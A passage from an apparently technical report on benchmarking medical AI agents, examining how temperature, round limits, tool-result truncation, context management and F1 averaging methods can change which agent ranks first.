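Raising the temperature reduced consistency much more than accuracy. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 1.6 points of accuracy, but the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 88% to 60%. A team that measured only average accuracy would miss most of the effect.

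Larger models were far more consistent on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test. Llama 3.3 70B scored 80.5% at all three temperatures, and its share of consistent answers fell only from 98% to 94%. But in most of these experiments, Pinhanez and colleagues limited the model to three tokens, enough to name an option, so a small difference could not grow into a larger one, as it can when an agent works through dozens of rounds.

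Bellibatlu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on medical agents. They ran MedAgentBench tasks repeatedly on two small models and found that, as on MedQA, a higher temperature reduced consistency far more than pass rates. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on closed models that reject a temperature setting.

### Choosing a policy

ClinSeekAgent uses a temperature of 0 wherever the service accepts it. This rule is simple and removes deliberate randomness from the models it applies to. But those are mainly open models, so in practice open models may run at 0 while closed ones run at a default such as 1. An open model that works best at a higher temperature, as DeepSWE-preview does, would then look worse than it is.

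The rule does little harm to ClinSeekAgent's main finding, which comes from comparing each model with itself. Temperature matters more when Wu and colleagues rank closed models against open ones on the AgentEHR questions. A higher temperature might have raised or lowered the open models' scores.

PhysicianBench leaves every model at its provider's default temperature. This is possible for all models and matches what a hospital would get if it changed nothing. But a default can differ between two hosts of the same open model, and a host can change it without notice. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists failing to set the temperature explicitly among nine poor practices in software that uses language models. Testers who rely on defaults should at least record the value and the host wherever they can find them.

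Tuning the temperature for each model would avoid handicapping those that need a high or low value. But testers can tune only the models that accept the setting, which gives open models an advantage. As with the choice of harness, the best score is partly luck. Suppose a model is equally good at three temperatures and its score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If a tester runs it once at each temperature and reports the highest score, it will be about 1.3 points too high on average. Tuning on separate questions would again avoid this error but would require more data and more runs.

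A reasonable compromise is to use the developer's recommended temperature for open models, as Xiang and colleagues did in ObGynLongBench, and the default for closed ones. The temperatures will differ, but each will be a value that the model's developer chose and that no one tuned on the test questions. The evidence that the choice of temperature matters for agents comes mainly from one study of coding, so testers should check it on their own benchmark by rerunning the open models at temperature 0 on some of the questions. If the ranking changes, they should report both results.

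## Limits on the number of rounds

An agent that never gives an answer would keep searching a record forever, so every harness needs a round budget, which is the maximum number of rounds it allows before ending a run. The budget ranges from 8 to 200 in the six medical benchmarks compared earlier. Changing it can change which agent ranks first, even when the models, tools and questions stay the same.

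### What a round budget controls

Testers can cap rounds, tool calls, tokens, time or money, but each of these limits leaves room for agents to differ:

| Same limit on | How two agents can still differ |
|---|---|
| Rounds | One sends a single search per round, the other sends ten |
| Tool calls | One fetches a single laboratory value per call, the other a whole table |
| Tokens | One spends them on reading results, the other on reasoning |
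| Time | One completes more rounds because its provider's servers are faster |
| Money | One completes more rounds because its model is cheaper |

Suppose two agents each need 12 searches to answer a question. One sends a single search per round and answers in round 13, while the other sends four per round and answers in round 4. With a limit of 8 rounds, only the second agent can answer, although both need the same number of searches. However, the second agent can't use the result of one search to choose another in the same round.

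In the adrenal disease run that Liu and colleagues show, Claude Opus 4.6 sent its first six searches in one round. MedAgentBench allows eight rounds, and the same searches would use up six of them.

Models also differ in how many searches they send at once. Wu and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with the version they had trained on ClinSeekAgent runs. In the first round of reading patient data, the trained version read an average of 5.2 tables, compared with one for the original model.

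In the simplest loop, later rounds cost more than earlier ones because the model rereads a longer history. If the instruction has s tokens and each round adds r tokens, the model reads this many tokens over n rounds:

ns + rn(n − 1)/2

With s = 2,000 and r = 1,000, the model reads a total of 44,000 tokens over 8 rounds and 1,325,000 over 50. Allowing about six times as many rounds therefore increases the total about 30 times.

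### What the harness does at the limit

An agent may reach the limit before it has submitted an answer. The harness can then do one of the following:

- Count the run as a failure. Jiang and colleagues do this in MedAgentBench. In AgentEHR, Liao and colleagues class such a run as "No Prediction".
- Ask for an answer. The search agent in ObGynLongBench gets 20 rounds and then an order to answer. ClinSeekAgent's extra round for two open models is similar, but it deals with the limit on output.
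- Score the work so far. This is possible when the agent writes to the record, because its orders and notes exist even if it never finishes.

Asking for an answer when a run reaches the round limit, instead of counting the run as a failure, raises the overall score by h × g, where h is the share of runs that reach the limit and g is the average score of those answers. If 20% of runs reach the limit and 40% of their answers are correct, the score rises by 8 percentage points.

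Some of this gain can come from guessing. If 10% of patients die in hospital, an agent that always predicts survival is right for 90% of patients without reading any records. An agent can also get an F1 score above zero by listing common diagnoses.

Partial credit for unfinished work can reward an agent for work that could harm the patient. For example, an agent might order a blood thinner but reach the round limit before it orders the blood test needed to monitor the drug. A score that counts correct orders would still give it credit for the blood thinner. PhysicianBench's main score avoids this problem because it counts a task as solved only if the agent completes all of it.

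### Two agents and two budgets

Suppose Agent A answers quickly, while Agent B searches more thoroughly first. Both attempt the same 100 questions, and the harness counts unfinished runs as failures. The numbers are an illustration:

| Questions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by round 8 | 40 | 25 |
| Unfinished after round 8 | 12 | 60 |
| Solved by round 50 | 45 | 60 |

Agent A wins by 15 questions when the limit is 8 rounds, but Agent B wins by 15 when the limit is 50. If both scores rise linearly between these limits, the agents tie at a limit of 29 rounds.

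What the harness does when an agent reaches the round limit can also change which agent wins. Suppose it asks for an answer after round 8, and a third of these forced answers are right. Agent A's score rises from 40 correct answers to 44, and Agent B's rises from 25 to 45, so Agent B now wins even with the small limit.

### One round of searches against many

Wu and colleagues tested an extreme limit with Single-Pass Retrieval, the variant of ClinSeekAgent that has to send all its searches at once and that missed the brain bleed in the earlier example. It has the same tools and the same access to the record. These are the F1 scores, with losses calculated before rounding:

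| Model and questions | Single-Pass Retrieval | Many rounds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, text | 58.5 | 63.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, text | 57.6 | 59.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, images | 62.6 | 68.8 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, images | 61.2 | 62.5 | 1.4 |

The loss of 1.4 points could be due to chance, since its 95% interval includes zero. Claude Opus 5 comes first in every comparison, but its lead depends heavily on the round limit. On the text questions, it leads by 4.6 points with many rounds and by 0.9 points with one round of searches.

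Following up on earlier results also helped GPT-5.6 Sol predict which hospital unit a patient would move to next. The transfer was still pending, so the model widened its search period and found the unit that had taken the same patient after a similar orthopaedic visit two weeks earlier.

The experiment shows that one round of searches is too few for these questions, but it doesn't show that 200 rounds are better than 20. With a limit of 200, the agents made only 5 to 10 model calls per question on average. A much lower limit would probably have given similar scores, unless a few difficult questions needed far more rounds than average.

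### How close agents come to the limit

Agents in AgentEHR reached the limit much more often. Liao and colleagues allowed several agent designs up to 100 rounds. On diagnosis questions, a design called ReSum often used all 100. ReSum periodically replaces the history with a summary, and Liao and colleagues explain that the agent then searches again for details the summary left out. Their own design, RetroSum, adds a summary but keeps the history, and its runs most often took 20 to 40 rounds.

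ReasoningBank, a design that gives the agent advice drawn from earlier runs, had the most trouble with the round limit. On weaker models, nearly 500 of its runs on a set of 528 diagnosis questions reached the limit. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, its average F1 was 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the basic form of RetroSum. With the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, both designs scored 0.25.

A higher round limit might not have helped the runs that reached the limit, since an agent stuck in a loop can waste another 100 rounds. Telling the agent to answer might have helped more if it had already found useful evidence. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does the "No Prediction" label, which also covers empty answers and tool calls in the wrong format.

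An agent that finishes early may be stopping too soon rather than working efficiently. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, one version of the ReflecTool design finished 316 runs in 10 to 20 rounds, and Liao and colleagues suspect that it often stopped before checking other possible diagnoses. Its F1 was 0.16, slightly below ReSum's 0.18.

In PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues report the average number of tool calls per task. Six of the 12 models show how loosely this number is related to success:

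| Model | Tool calls per task | Tasks solved in a single run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.9 | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.2 | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.2 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 27.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.4 | 17.0% |
| Grok-4.20 | 16.7 | 5.3% |

Across all 12 models, the correlation between calls and tasks solved is only about 0.3. Kimi K2.6 made about as many calls as GPT-5.5 but solved far fewer tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 made the fewest calls and still came third.

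This column, labelled "#Turns" in the paper, counts tool calls, but the limit of 100 applies to rounds. Every round except the last contains at least one call, so each model used fewer than half of its 100 allowed rounds on average.

A cap of 30 tool calls would cut short an average run of GPT-5.5 but not one of Claude Opus 4.7. On the tasks where GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, it also made markedly more calls, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this deeper search kept its answers closer to the record. If so, a tight cap would reduce its lead.

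### A forced answer instead of a zero

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rule for runs that reach the limit can matter. They tested models outside medicine, on questions about small details in pictures. The models can zoom in on part of the picture up to 12 times, and a run that uses all 12 zooms without giving an answer counts as wrong.

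In one experiment, the tool returned a random part of the picture instead of the part the model had asked for. Three models often noticed the mismatch and kept trying until they reached the limit. The team then repeated the experiment with a different rule, under which a model at the limit had to answer at once. These are the results on 191 questions, in percent:

| Result | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
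|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a working tool | 87.8 | 91.1 | 86.4 |
| Runs that reached the limit with the faulty tool | 84.8 | 59.2 | 50.3 |
| Accuracy with the faulty tool, no answer counted as wrong | 23.6 | 30.4 | 38.2 |
| Accuracy with the faulty tool, answer forced at the limit | 36.6 | 73.0 | 69.6 |

Forcing an answer raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 42.6 points and reversed the ranking of the two Qwen models. The smaller model led by 7.8 points when missing answers counted as wrong, but trailed by 3.4 points when the models had to answer.

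The smaller model's lead under the original rule is fairly secure, because it appeared in two further runs. The larger model's lead under the new rule could be chance, because its standard error is about 3.3 points by the rule of thumb for paired differences given earlier. The new rule removed the smaller model's lead, but one run can't establish that the larger model is better.

Forced answers were often right partly because the models could see the whole image from the start. The two Qwen models scored 84.2% and 82.0% without any tool. An agent that searches a health record starts with almost no information about the patient, so a forced answer would probably help it less.

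The rule on round limits matters most when a tool is faulty. With a working tool, both Qwen models made about one call per question, far below the limit of 12. With the faulty tool, they averaged 6.5 calls per question. A fault in a hospital's record system could similarly cause medical agents to make more calls and reach their limits.

### AgentClinic's limits on conversation

Testers were already measuring the effect of such limits in 2024. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024), in *AgentClinic*, asked a model to play a doctor and reach a diagnosis by talking to a patient, played by another model. The doctor could also request examinations and test results. The standard limit was 20 interactions, and with GPT-4 as the doctor, the team also tried four other limits:

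| Interactions allowed | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 38% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 25 | 48% |
| 30 | 43% |

Halving the round limit from 20 to 10 halved the accuracy. Part of this loss came from runs in which the doctor gave no diagnosis, so it reflects the rule for handling runs that reach the limit as well as missing information.

The fall in accuracy above 20 rounds is more surprising. If GPT-4 had behaved the same way at every limit, a higher limit could only have added correct diagnoses, apart from chance. Some of the fall may be chance, since the score at 20 has a margin of 3.3 points either way. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that longer conversations were harder for the model to process. Current models can handle much longer texts than GPT-4 could, so this experiment doesn't show which limit is best for them.

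### Tight and loose limits

The main arguments for a tight limit are cost, delay and clinical urgency. If a round takes five seconds, 8 rounds take 40 seconds and 200 take almost 17 minutes. A doctor treating a patient with a suspected brain bleed can't wait 17 minutes for a list of likely causes, but a hospital that reviews records overnight can.

Rounds are only a rough measure of cost or delay. AgentEHR (Liao et al.) reports that the plain loop averaged 2.06 million input tokens and 159 seconds per question, while RetroSum averaged 0.42 million tokens and 133 seconds. RetroSum cut tokens by 80% but time by only 16%, so a team that cares about delay should limit time directly.

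A tight limit does little harm if the rounds it removes are wasted, and evidence from web search suggests that some are. In *WebClipper*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) took records of an agent's successful searches, removed the steps that had not contributed to the answer, and trained the agent on what remained. Across four tests, the agent then used 21% fewer rounds on average with about the same accuracy.

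But this agent learned to search more efficiently, whereas a limit stops an agent at whatever point it has reached. Telling an agent to avoid unnecessary calls didn't work well either. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, this instruction reduced the average only from 63.7 rounds to 62.8, while accuracy fell from 41.0% to 37.3%.

Testers rarely know in advance how many rounds a question needs, which is an argument for a loose limit. A limit of 8 suits MedAgentBench's short tasks, but for open-ended questions, a low limit favours agents that answer quickly over those that check their work. A high limit adds few rounds when agents stop by themselves, as they usually did in ClinSeekAgent.

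The main risk of a loose limit is that an agent gets stuck and wastes money. PhysicianBench's rule for stopping repetitive runs targets loops without penalizing long but useful searches. For most benchmarks, a loose limit with such a rule is better than a tight limit. Testers do need results for short runs when they evaluate agents for urgent care, but they can get many of these from the logs of a test with a loose limit.

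### Score-against-budget curves

Testers can show the score at every budget up to the limit instead of at the limit alone. For each question i, the harness records the score sᵢ and the round tᵢ in which the agent submitted its answer. With N questions, the score at a budget of b rounds is

S(b) = (1/N) × the sum of sᵢ over all questions with tᵢ ≤ b

The formula counts a run as a failure if it needs more than b rounds. It works for right-or-wrong answers and for F1, and it requires no extra runs. Wang, Xie and colleagues draw such curves for their web agents. In the invented example, the curves would show Agent A ahead at 8 rounds, Agent B ahead at 50, and the point where they cross.

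The same logs can also produce curves against tool calls, seconds or dollars if the harness records them. A hospital that needs an answer within a minute could then compare the agents at 60 seconds.

To draw a curve for forced answers, testers have to copy each run at several points, such as rounds 8, 20 and 50, and ask each copy for an answer. This adds one model call per point but doesn't require repeating the searches.

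Both methods assume that the agent would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. An agent told it has only 8 rounds may send more searches at once or skip a check. If the harness shows the agent its budget, testers need to run the agent separately at each budget, as in AgentClinic.

A curve is also more informative than a single number that combines accuracy and efficiency. Wang, Xie and colleagues propose such a number, the F-AE score. With accuracy A, an average of R rounds and a budget of M rounds, it is

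F-AE = 2A(1 − R/M) / (A + 1 − R/M)

The result depends on M. On BrowseComp, one version of their agent solved 42.7% of the questions in an average of 56.5 rounds, and another solved 46.7% in 60.4. With M set to 100, the first version scores slightly higher, 0.431 against 0.428. With M set to 600, the round budget of another web agent, MiroThinker, the same results would give 0.58 for the first version and 0.61 for the second, reversing their order.

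## Limits on the length of tool results

A health record can be far longer than a model's context window. In *FHIR-AgentBench*, Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) adapted 2,931 clinicians' questions from an older benchmark to real hospital records in the FHIR format and found that the average patient's record takes up about 3 million tokens. Putting the whole record into the prompt consistently failed, so they gave the agents search tools. One tool fetches every entry of a given type, such as all of a patient's laboratory results and vital signs, so a single call can still return more text than the context window holds.

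Many harnesses truncate long tool results before passing them to the model. If this removes the fact that determines the answer, the agent has to search again or answer without it.

### From characters to tokens

Liu and colleagues cut each tool result in PhysicianBench after 10,000 characters, and Wu and colleagues cut each result in ClinSeekAgent after 100,000. At about four characters per token, these limits are 2,500 and 25,000 tokens. The table shows how many full-length results would fit into a context window that held nothing else:

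| Context window | Results of 10,000 characters | Results of 100,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 12 | 1 |
| 64,000 tokens | 25 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 400 | 40 |

Lee, Bach and colleagues limited every model to 32,000 tokens for fairness, and Liao and colleagues capped the context in AgentEHR at 64,000. Under ClinSeekAgent's limit on tool results, two broad searches could nearly fill a 64,000-token window, leaving little room for the instruction, the model's reasoning and its answer.

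The conversion from characters to tokens is rough. FHIR data usually needs more tokens per character than ordinary prose because it is full of brackets, codes and identifiers. At three characters per token, only one result of 100,000 characters would fit into 64,000 tokens. Chinese text also needs more tokens per character, so ObGynLongBench's limit of 10,000 characters per passage probably allows several times as many tokens as PhysicianBench's limit.

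How much data fits within a limit also depends on its format. An average record in FHIR-AgentBench has about 9,000 entries, averaging some 330 tokens or 1,300 characters each. At that length, seven entries would fit within PhysicianBench's limit and about 75 within ClinSeekAgent's. In a database table, a laboratory result can take up a row of perhaps 120 characters.

ClinSeekAgent's limit probably affects few results. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 3,000 questions to collect training data, and 2,947 runs ended with an answer. Of these, 2,681 were no longer than 52,000 tokens. Three full-length results would take about 75,000 tokens, so at least 91% of the completed runs contained at most two such results.

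### Other ways to lose text

An agent can also lose information that it has already read:

| Event | What the model no longer sees | Can the agent get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness cuts one result | The end of that result | Yes, with a narrower search |
| The harness drops old history | The earliest rounds | Yes, by repeating the search |
| A summary replaces the history | Whatever the summary left out | Yes, by repeating the search |
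| The context window overflows and the run ends | Everything | No |

With a tighter limit on each tool result, the context window fills more slowly, so the harness can run more rounds before it has to drop or summarize old ones. Two benchmarks with the same context window but different result limits can therefore lose different information.

### A laboratory value beyond the cut

In this invented example, an agent has to decide whether a hospital patient should keep taking a potassium supplement. Doctors prescribed it because the patient's potassium was low on the first day, at 3.2 mmol/L. By the morning of the seventh day, the level has risen to 5.9, which is too high, and more potassium could disturb the heartbeat.

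The agent asks for all laboratory results of the past week. The tool finds 400 results of 120 characters each, or 48,000 characters in total, and lists the oldest first. The last potassium value is number 391. With a limit of 10,000 characters, the model sees only the first 83 results, which cover about a day and a half. What happens next depends on the harness:

| Harness | Extra searches needed | Latest potassium value the agent sees |
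|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100,000 characters | 0 | 5.9 |
| Limit of 10,000, no notice of the cut | – | 3.4, from the second day |
| Limit of 10,000, with a notice and a filter | 1 | 5.9 |
| Limit of 10,000, with a notice and a "next page" command | 4 | 5.9 |
| Limit of 10,000, newest results first | 0 | 5.9 |

Without a notice that results are missing, the agent may recommend more potassium, although a careful model might detect that a week of results stops on the second day. With a notice, the agent can search for potassium alone and receive seven rows, or 840 characters. It could also page through the full results, but the value is on the fifth page, and four extra searches could use half of an eight-round limit.

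Listing the newest results first would keep the last potassium value visible without a truncation notice, but it would hide the first day's value instead. The 400 results would take 520,000 characters in FHIR format, at 1,300 characters per entry. Even a limit of 100,000 characters would then hide the last potassium value if the oldest results came first.

Shortening a tool result can also make existing data look absent. In FHIR-AgentBench, about 24% of the questions have an empty correct answer, for instance because the patient never had the test in question. An agent that finds no such test in a shortened result can't tell whether the patient never had it or the record of it was cut off.

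### What agents do after a cut

PhysicianBench's harness adds a notice to every result it shortens. The notice gives the result's original length in characters and suggests narrowing the search by code or date, or asking for fewer entries. Wu and colleagues don't mention such a notice when they describe ClinSeekAgent's limit.

The best evidence on whether notices help comes from programming. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) examined 600 published runs by two open models in two harnesses. The runs contain 56,164 tool results, of which 518 (0.9%) had been cut. Because each run has many results, these cuts affected 367 of the 600 runs.

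In 468 cases, the notice that text was missing also included advice on how to recover, such as searching for a particular phrase. The agent's next action was a narrower search in 76.9% of these cases, compared with 44.0% of the 50 cases without advice. No agent repeated the same command.

The difference is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the two kinds of notice were not assigned at random and may have followed different commands, some easier to narrow than others. Kumar also points out that the runs do not show whether the agents recovered the right text. The collection leaves out runs that reached their round limit, so it would not include an agent that kept rereading a long file until it ran out of rounds.

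An agent can also shorten a result itself by limiting how many entries it requests. In the PhysicianBench run about the woman with adrenal disease, Claude Opus 4.6 first asked for up to 20 diagnoses and received 20. It later raised the maximum to 50 and received 47. If it had stopped after the first search, it would have missed 27 entries even though the harness had cut nothing.

### How a limit could reverse a ranking

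A tight limit does the most harm to agents that make broad requests. Suppose Agent A fetches whole tables and Agent B searches for single tests. With a limit of 100,000 characters, Agent A solves 60 of 100 questions and Agent B solves 54. The limit is then lowered to 10,000 characters. If 12 of Agent A's correct answers depend on values beyond that point, and it does not search again, its score falls to 48. Agent B's results are short enough to fit within the lower limit, so it still solves 54 and now ranks first.

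Real models differ in this way. In the ClinSeekAgent tests, after its first look at the data, the original small Qwen model used 13% of its reading calls to look up specific values, compared with 36% for the version that Wu and colleagues trained. Four in five of the original model's SQL queries on the record simply selected all columns of a table. A tighter limit might therefore widen the gap between the two models, although the trained version also reads more tables and so has more results that could reach the limit.

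No published test of medical agents appears to vary the tool-result limit while keeping everything else the same, so there is no direct evidence that this limit changes which agent ranks first. Liu et al. and Wu et al. each used one limit for all models.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested a truncation setting on 12 programming tasks, and the result was inconclusive. A test this small can detect only a very large effect. If an agent solves about half the tasks and runs each one once per setting, the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points by the rule of thumb for paired scores. Such a test also needs to record whether any tool result reached the limit. Otherwise, equal scores could mean either that truncation did no harm or that the harness never truncated anything.

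### Dropping and summarizing old history

The medical evidence is stronger for the handling of old history. Liao and colleagues ran five models on AgentEHR with the plain loop, with ReSum's summaries in place of the history, and with RetroSum's summaries alongside it. These are the average F1 scores over six kinds of question, with RetroSum in its basic form:

| Model | Plain loop | ReSum | RetroSum |
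|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.250 | 0.224 | 0.261 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.230 | 0.229 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.180 | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.196 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, compressed | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.180 |

Grok-4.1-fast leads GPT-5-mini by 2.0 points in the plain loop and by 1.8 with RetroSum, but trails it by 0.5 with ReSum, a gap that chance could explain. Grok's own loss with ReSum is larger, and more than half of it comes from questions about laboratory tests, where its F1 falls from 0.186 to 0.088. Liao and colleagues conclude that ReSum's summaries hurt strong models more by losing details than they help by shortening the text. ReSum raised the scores of all three Qwen models, so a team that tested only those would have reason to adopt it and could then underrate Grok.

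In a separate experiment on diagnosis questions, Liao and colleagues reduced the context cap in stages from 64,000 tokens to 8,000, which is enough for three full-length PhysicianBench results. The plain loop and ReSum lost much of their accuracy, while RetroSum's stayed about the same. Every ten rounds, RetroSum rewrites its summary using the whole history, so it can restore an early finding that later becomes relevant.

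This experiment shows that the context cap can change the gap between agent designs. It compares ways of managing the history, so it can't show whether a smaller cap would change how the models rank.

### The whole record in one prompt

If cutting text causes errors, a model that reads the whole record should do better. Wu and colleagues tested this with a variant called Full-Record Input. The model gets no tools. Its prompt contains everything in the patient's record up to the cut-off time, and if the record does not fit into the 100,000-token window, the harness removes the oldest entries first. These are the F1 scores:

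| Model and questions | Curated Input | Full-Record Input | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, text | 61.7 | 62.6 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, text | 57.8 | 59.6 | 59.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, images | 66.5 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, images | 60.0 | 60.3 | 62.5 |

On the text questions, the difference between Full-Record Input and the agent could be due to chance for both models. On the image questions, the agent's lead is statistically significant. Claude Opus 5 comes first in every column.

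Wu and colleagues also divided the text questions by the length of the patient's record. The table gives the agent's lead in points:

| Tokens in the record | Questions | Lead over Full-Record Input: Opus 5 / Sol | Lead over Curated Input: Opus 5 / Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30,000 | 467 | 0.0 / −1.8 | 0.0 / +0.7 |
| 30,000 to 83,000 | 381 | +1.5 / −0.6 | +2.0 / −1.1 |
| 83,000 to 250,000 | 432 | +1.6 / −0.3 | +1.7 / +0.4 |
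| Over 250,000 | 520 | +2.1 / +1.3 | +4.6 / +5.3 |

Full-Record Input loses text only in the last two rows, because the harness reserves part of the window for reasoning and the answer. At 250,000 tokens, the prompt omits about two thirds of the record. The agent has its largest leads in this group, where its leads over Curated Input are statistically significant.

But cutting the record seems to have little effect at first. The agent's lead over Full-Record Input changes by only 0.1 points for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol between the second row, where the whole record fits, and the third, where it does not. This may be because the oldest entries rarely matter for predicting what happens next. Patients with very long records also differ from other patients in other ways, so comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of length.

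A model can also overlook a fact that is in the prompt. In the hospital transfer question described earlier, the agent found its answer in a previous stay, which appeared about a quarter of the way through the full record. With Full-Record Input, GPT-5.6 Sol instead copied a phrase that was not the name of a hospital unit from near the end of the prompt.

Older notes matter more when doctors ask about a patient's history. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) generated questions from the notes of 68 patients and kept 508 that physicians had checked. For 63 of them (12%), the earliest fact needed for the answer was more than 180,000 tokens back. One of their setups fills the prompt with the most recent notes, up to 180,000 tokens, so it leaves out at least one relevant fact for each of these 63 questions.

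Choosing the right passages can help more than a longer prompt. Cahoon and colleagues compared two ways of giving models patient notes: filling the context window with recent notes, or searching for the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question. With the search, models found at least as many relevant facts while using 69% fewer tokens on average. The share of relevant facts found rose by 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but only 0.03 for GPT 5.4 Nano, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.25 to 0.10. When Claude Opus 4.7 was run as an agent that searched in several rounds, its share was 0.08 lower than with recent notes.

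### Running out of context

An agent can lose a whole run when its context window overflows. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same 178 requests, 59 of them about clinical or health topics, from users of a scientific agent service. Of the 1,602 runs, 224 reached a context limit. Three language models judged the results by majority vote. They rated 47.4% of the normally completed runs fully successful and did not rate any run that reached a context limit as successful.

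Transcripts broke off mainly in two models, Nemotron 3 Ultra (64.6% of runs) and Muse Spark 1.2 (52.8%). The rate was at most 3.9% for each of the four highest-scoring models. The size of the context window does not explain this difference. Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both have windows of about a million tokens, but Gemini's transcripts never broke off. Gemma 4 has the smallest window, at about 262,000 tokens, and its transcripts broke off in 7.9% of runs. Grok 4.5, with a window of 500,000 tokens, had a rate of 11.2%.

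Brueckner and colleagues attribute the difference to how fast a model fills its context window. About a quarter of Muse Spark 1.2's tool calls failed, and the judges noted aimless repeated calls in 30.5% of their assessments of it, compared with 5.1% across all models. Excluding the runs that ended early from the average would mainly raise the scores of weak models, but including them makes the ranking partly reflect how well each model's way of using tools suits the harness.

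Papers also use the word "truncation" when a model's own reply is cut off at the output limit. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of models and services on simulated office tasks. It varied the number of tools in the system, the number shown to the model, the length of the task and the format of the records, but not how much of a tool result the model could read. The tool results averaged only about 1,200 to 1,500 bytes.

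Showing the model 128 tools instead of 8 reduced success by 12.3 points, mostly in configurations whose replies often reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. In the six most affected configurations, raising this limit to 16,384 tokens reduced the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. The finding does not apply directly to tool results, but it shows that a limit can hurt some models badly and barely affect others. Failures caused by the reply limit also looked like difficulty in choosing a tool.

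### Choosing and checking a limit

The argument for a tight limit is that the model rereads every result in later rounds. If the 48,000 characters of laboratory results stay in the history for 20 more rounds, the model reads another 240,000 tokens. Many providers charge less for text that a model has read before, but that text still takes up space in the context window.

A tight limit can also add rounds, because the agent has to search again. In the programming runs that Kumar studied, the number of rounds explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a result explained only 4%. Rounds and cost are partly linked by definition, since the cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its rounds. Still, a limit that often forces a second search may not reduce the cost much.

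Another solution is to let the agent process a long result with code instead of reading it. In FHIR-AgentBench, some agents could write a program that searched the fetched entries and returned only what they needed. The best of the o4-mini agents worked this way over several rounds and answered 50.0% of the questions correctly. Similarly, an agent with SQL can query the highest potassium value of the week and receive one number.

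For results that the model reads, the safest choice on current evidence is a generous limit with a notice and a way to filter. Testers can then use the logs to check whether a tighter limit could have changed the ranking. If a share q of an agent's questions includes at least one result longer than the tighter limit, the agent's average score could change by at most q, apart from chance, because it would have received the same text on all other questions. If q is 4% for one agent and 3% for another, a lead of more than 7 points would remain under the tighter limit. For a smaller lead, testers need to rerun only the questions with long results.

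## Averaging F1 scores over patients

After the runs, testers have to turn hundreds or thousands of answers into one score per agent. Many medical questions ask for a list, such as all of a patient's diagnoses, and testers can average F1 over these lists in several ways. The choice of method can change which agent ranks first, even if no answer changes.

### Three ways to average

A label is one permitted answer, for instance one of the 283 diagnosis categories in AgentEHR. For each question i, the scoring program counts:

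- TPᵢ, the correct labels that the agent named (true positives)
- FPᵢ, the wrong labels that it named (false positives)
- FNᵢ, the correct labels that it missed (false negatives)

In these counts, precision is TPᵢ/(TPᵢ + FPᵢ), recall is TPᵢ/(TPᵢ + FNᵢ), and F1 is

F1ᵢ = 2TPᵢ / (2TPᵢ + FPᵢ + FNᵢ)

With N questions and L labels, the common averages are:

- Sample-wise F1 = (1/N) × Σᵢ F1ᵢ. Every question counts equally.
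- Micro F1 = 2ΣTPᵢ / (2ΣTPᵢ + ΣFPᵢ + ΣFNᵢ). The counts from all questions go into one pool, and the formula runs once.
- Macro F1 = (1/L) × Σₗ F1ₗ, where F1ₗ uses the counts for label l over all questions. Every label counts equally.

Micro and macro F1 are standard in research on medical coding, in which programs predict from a patient's notes which diagnosis and procedure codes hospital staff assign. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) notes that macro averages give much more weight to rare codes. *Entity Anchored ICD Coding* (2022) reports micro, macro and per-document averages because they serve different purposes. Micro F1 measures performance on the whole dataset, although a few documents with very many codes can sway it. The per-document average indicates how well a program is likely to do on the next document.

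### Two patients and two winners

Suppose patient A has one correct diagnosis and patient B has ten. Two systems give these answers:

| System | Patient A | Patient B | Sample-wise F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Names the correct diagnosis | Names 2 correct ones, no errors | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Y | Names a wrong diagnosis | Names 9 correct ones and 1 wrong one | 0.45 | 0.82 |

System X has an F1 of 1 for patient A and 4/12, or 0.33, for patient B, so its average is 0.67. System Y has an F1 of 0 for patient A and 18/20, or 0.90, for patient B, so its average is 0.45. Pooling the counts from both patients reverses the ranking. X has 3 true positives and 8 false negatives, so its micro F1 is 6/14, or 0.43. Y has 9 true positives, 2 false positives and 2 false negatives, so its micro F1 is 18/22, or 0.82.

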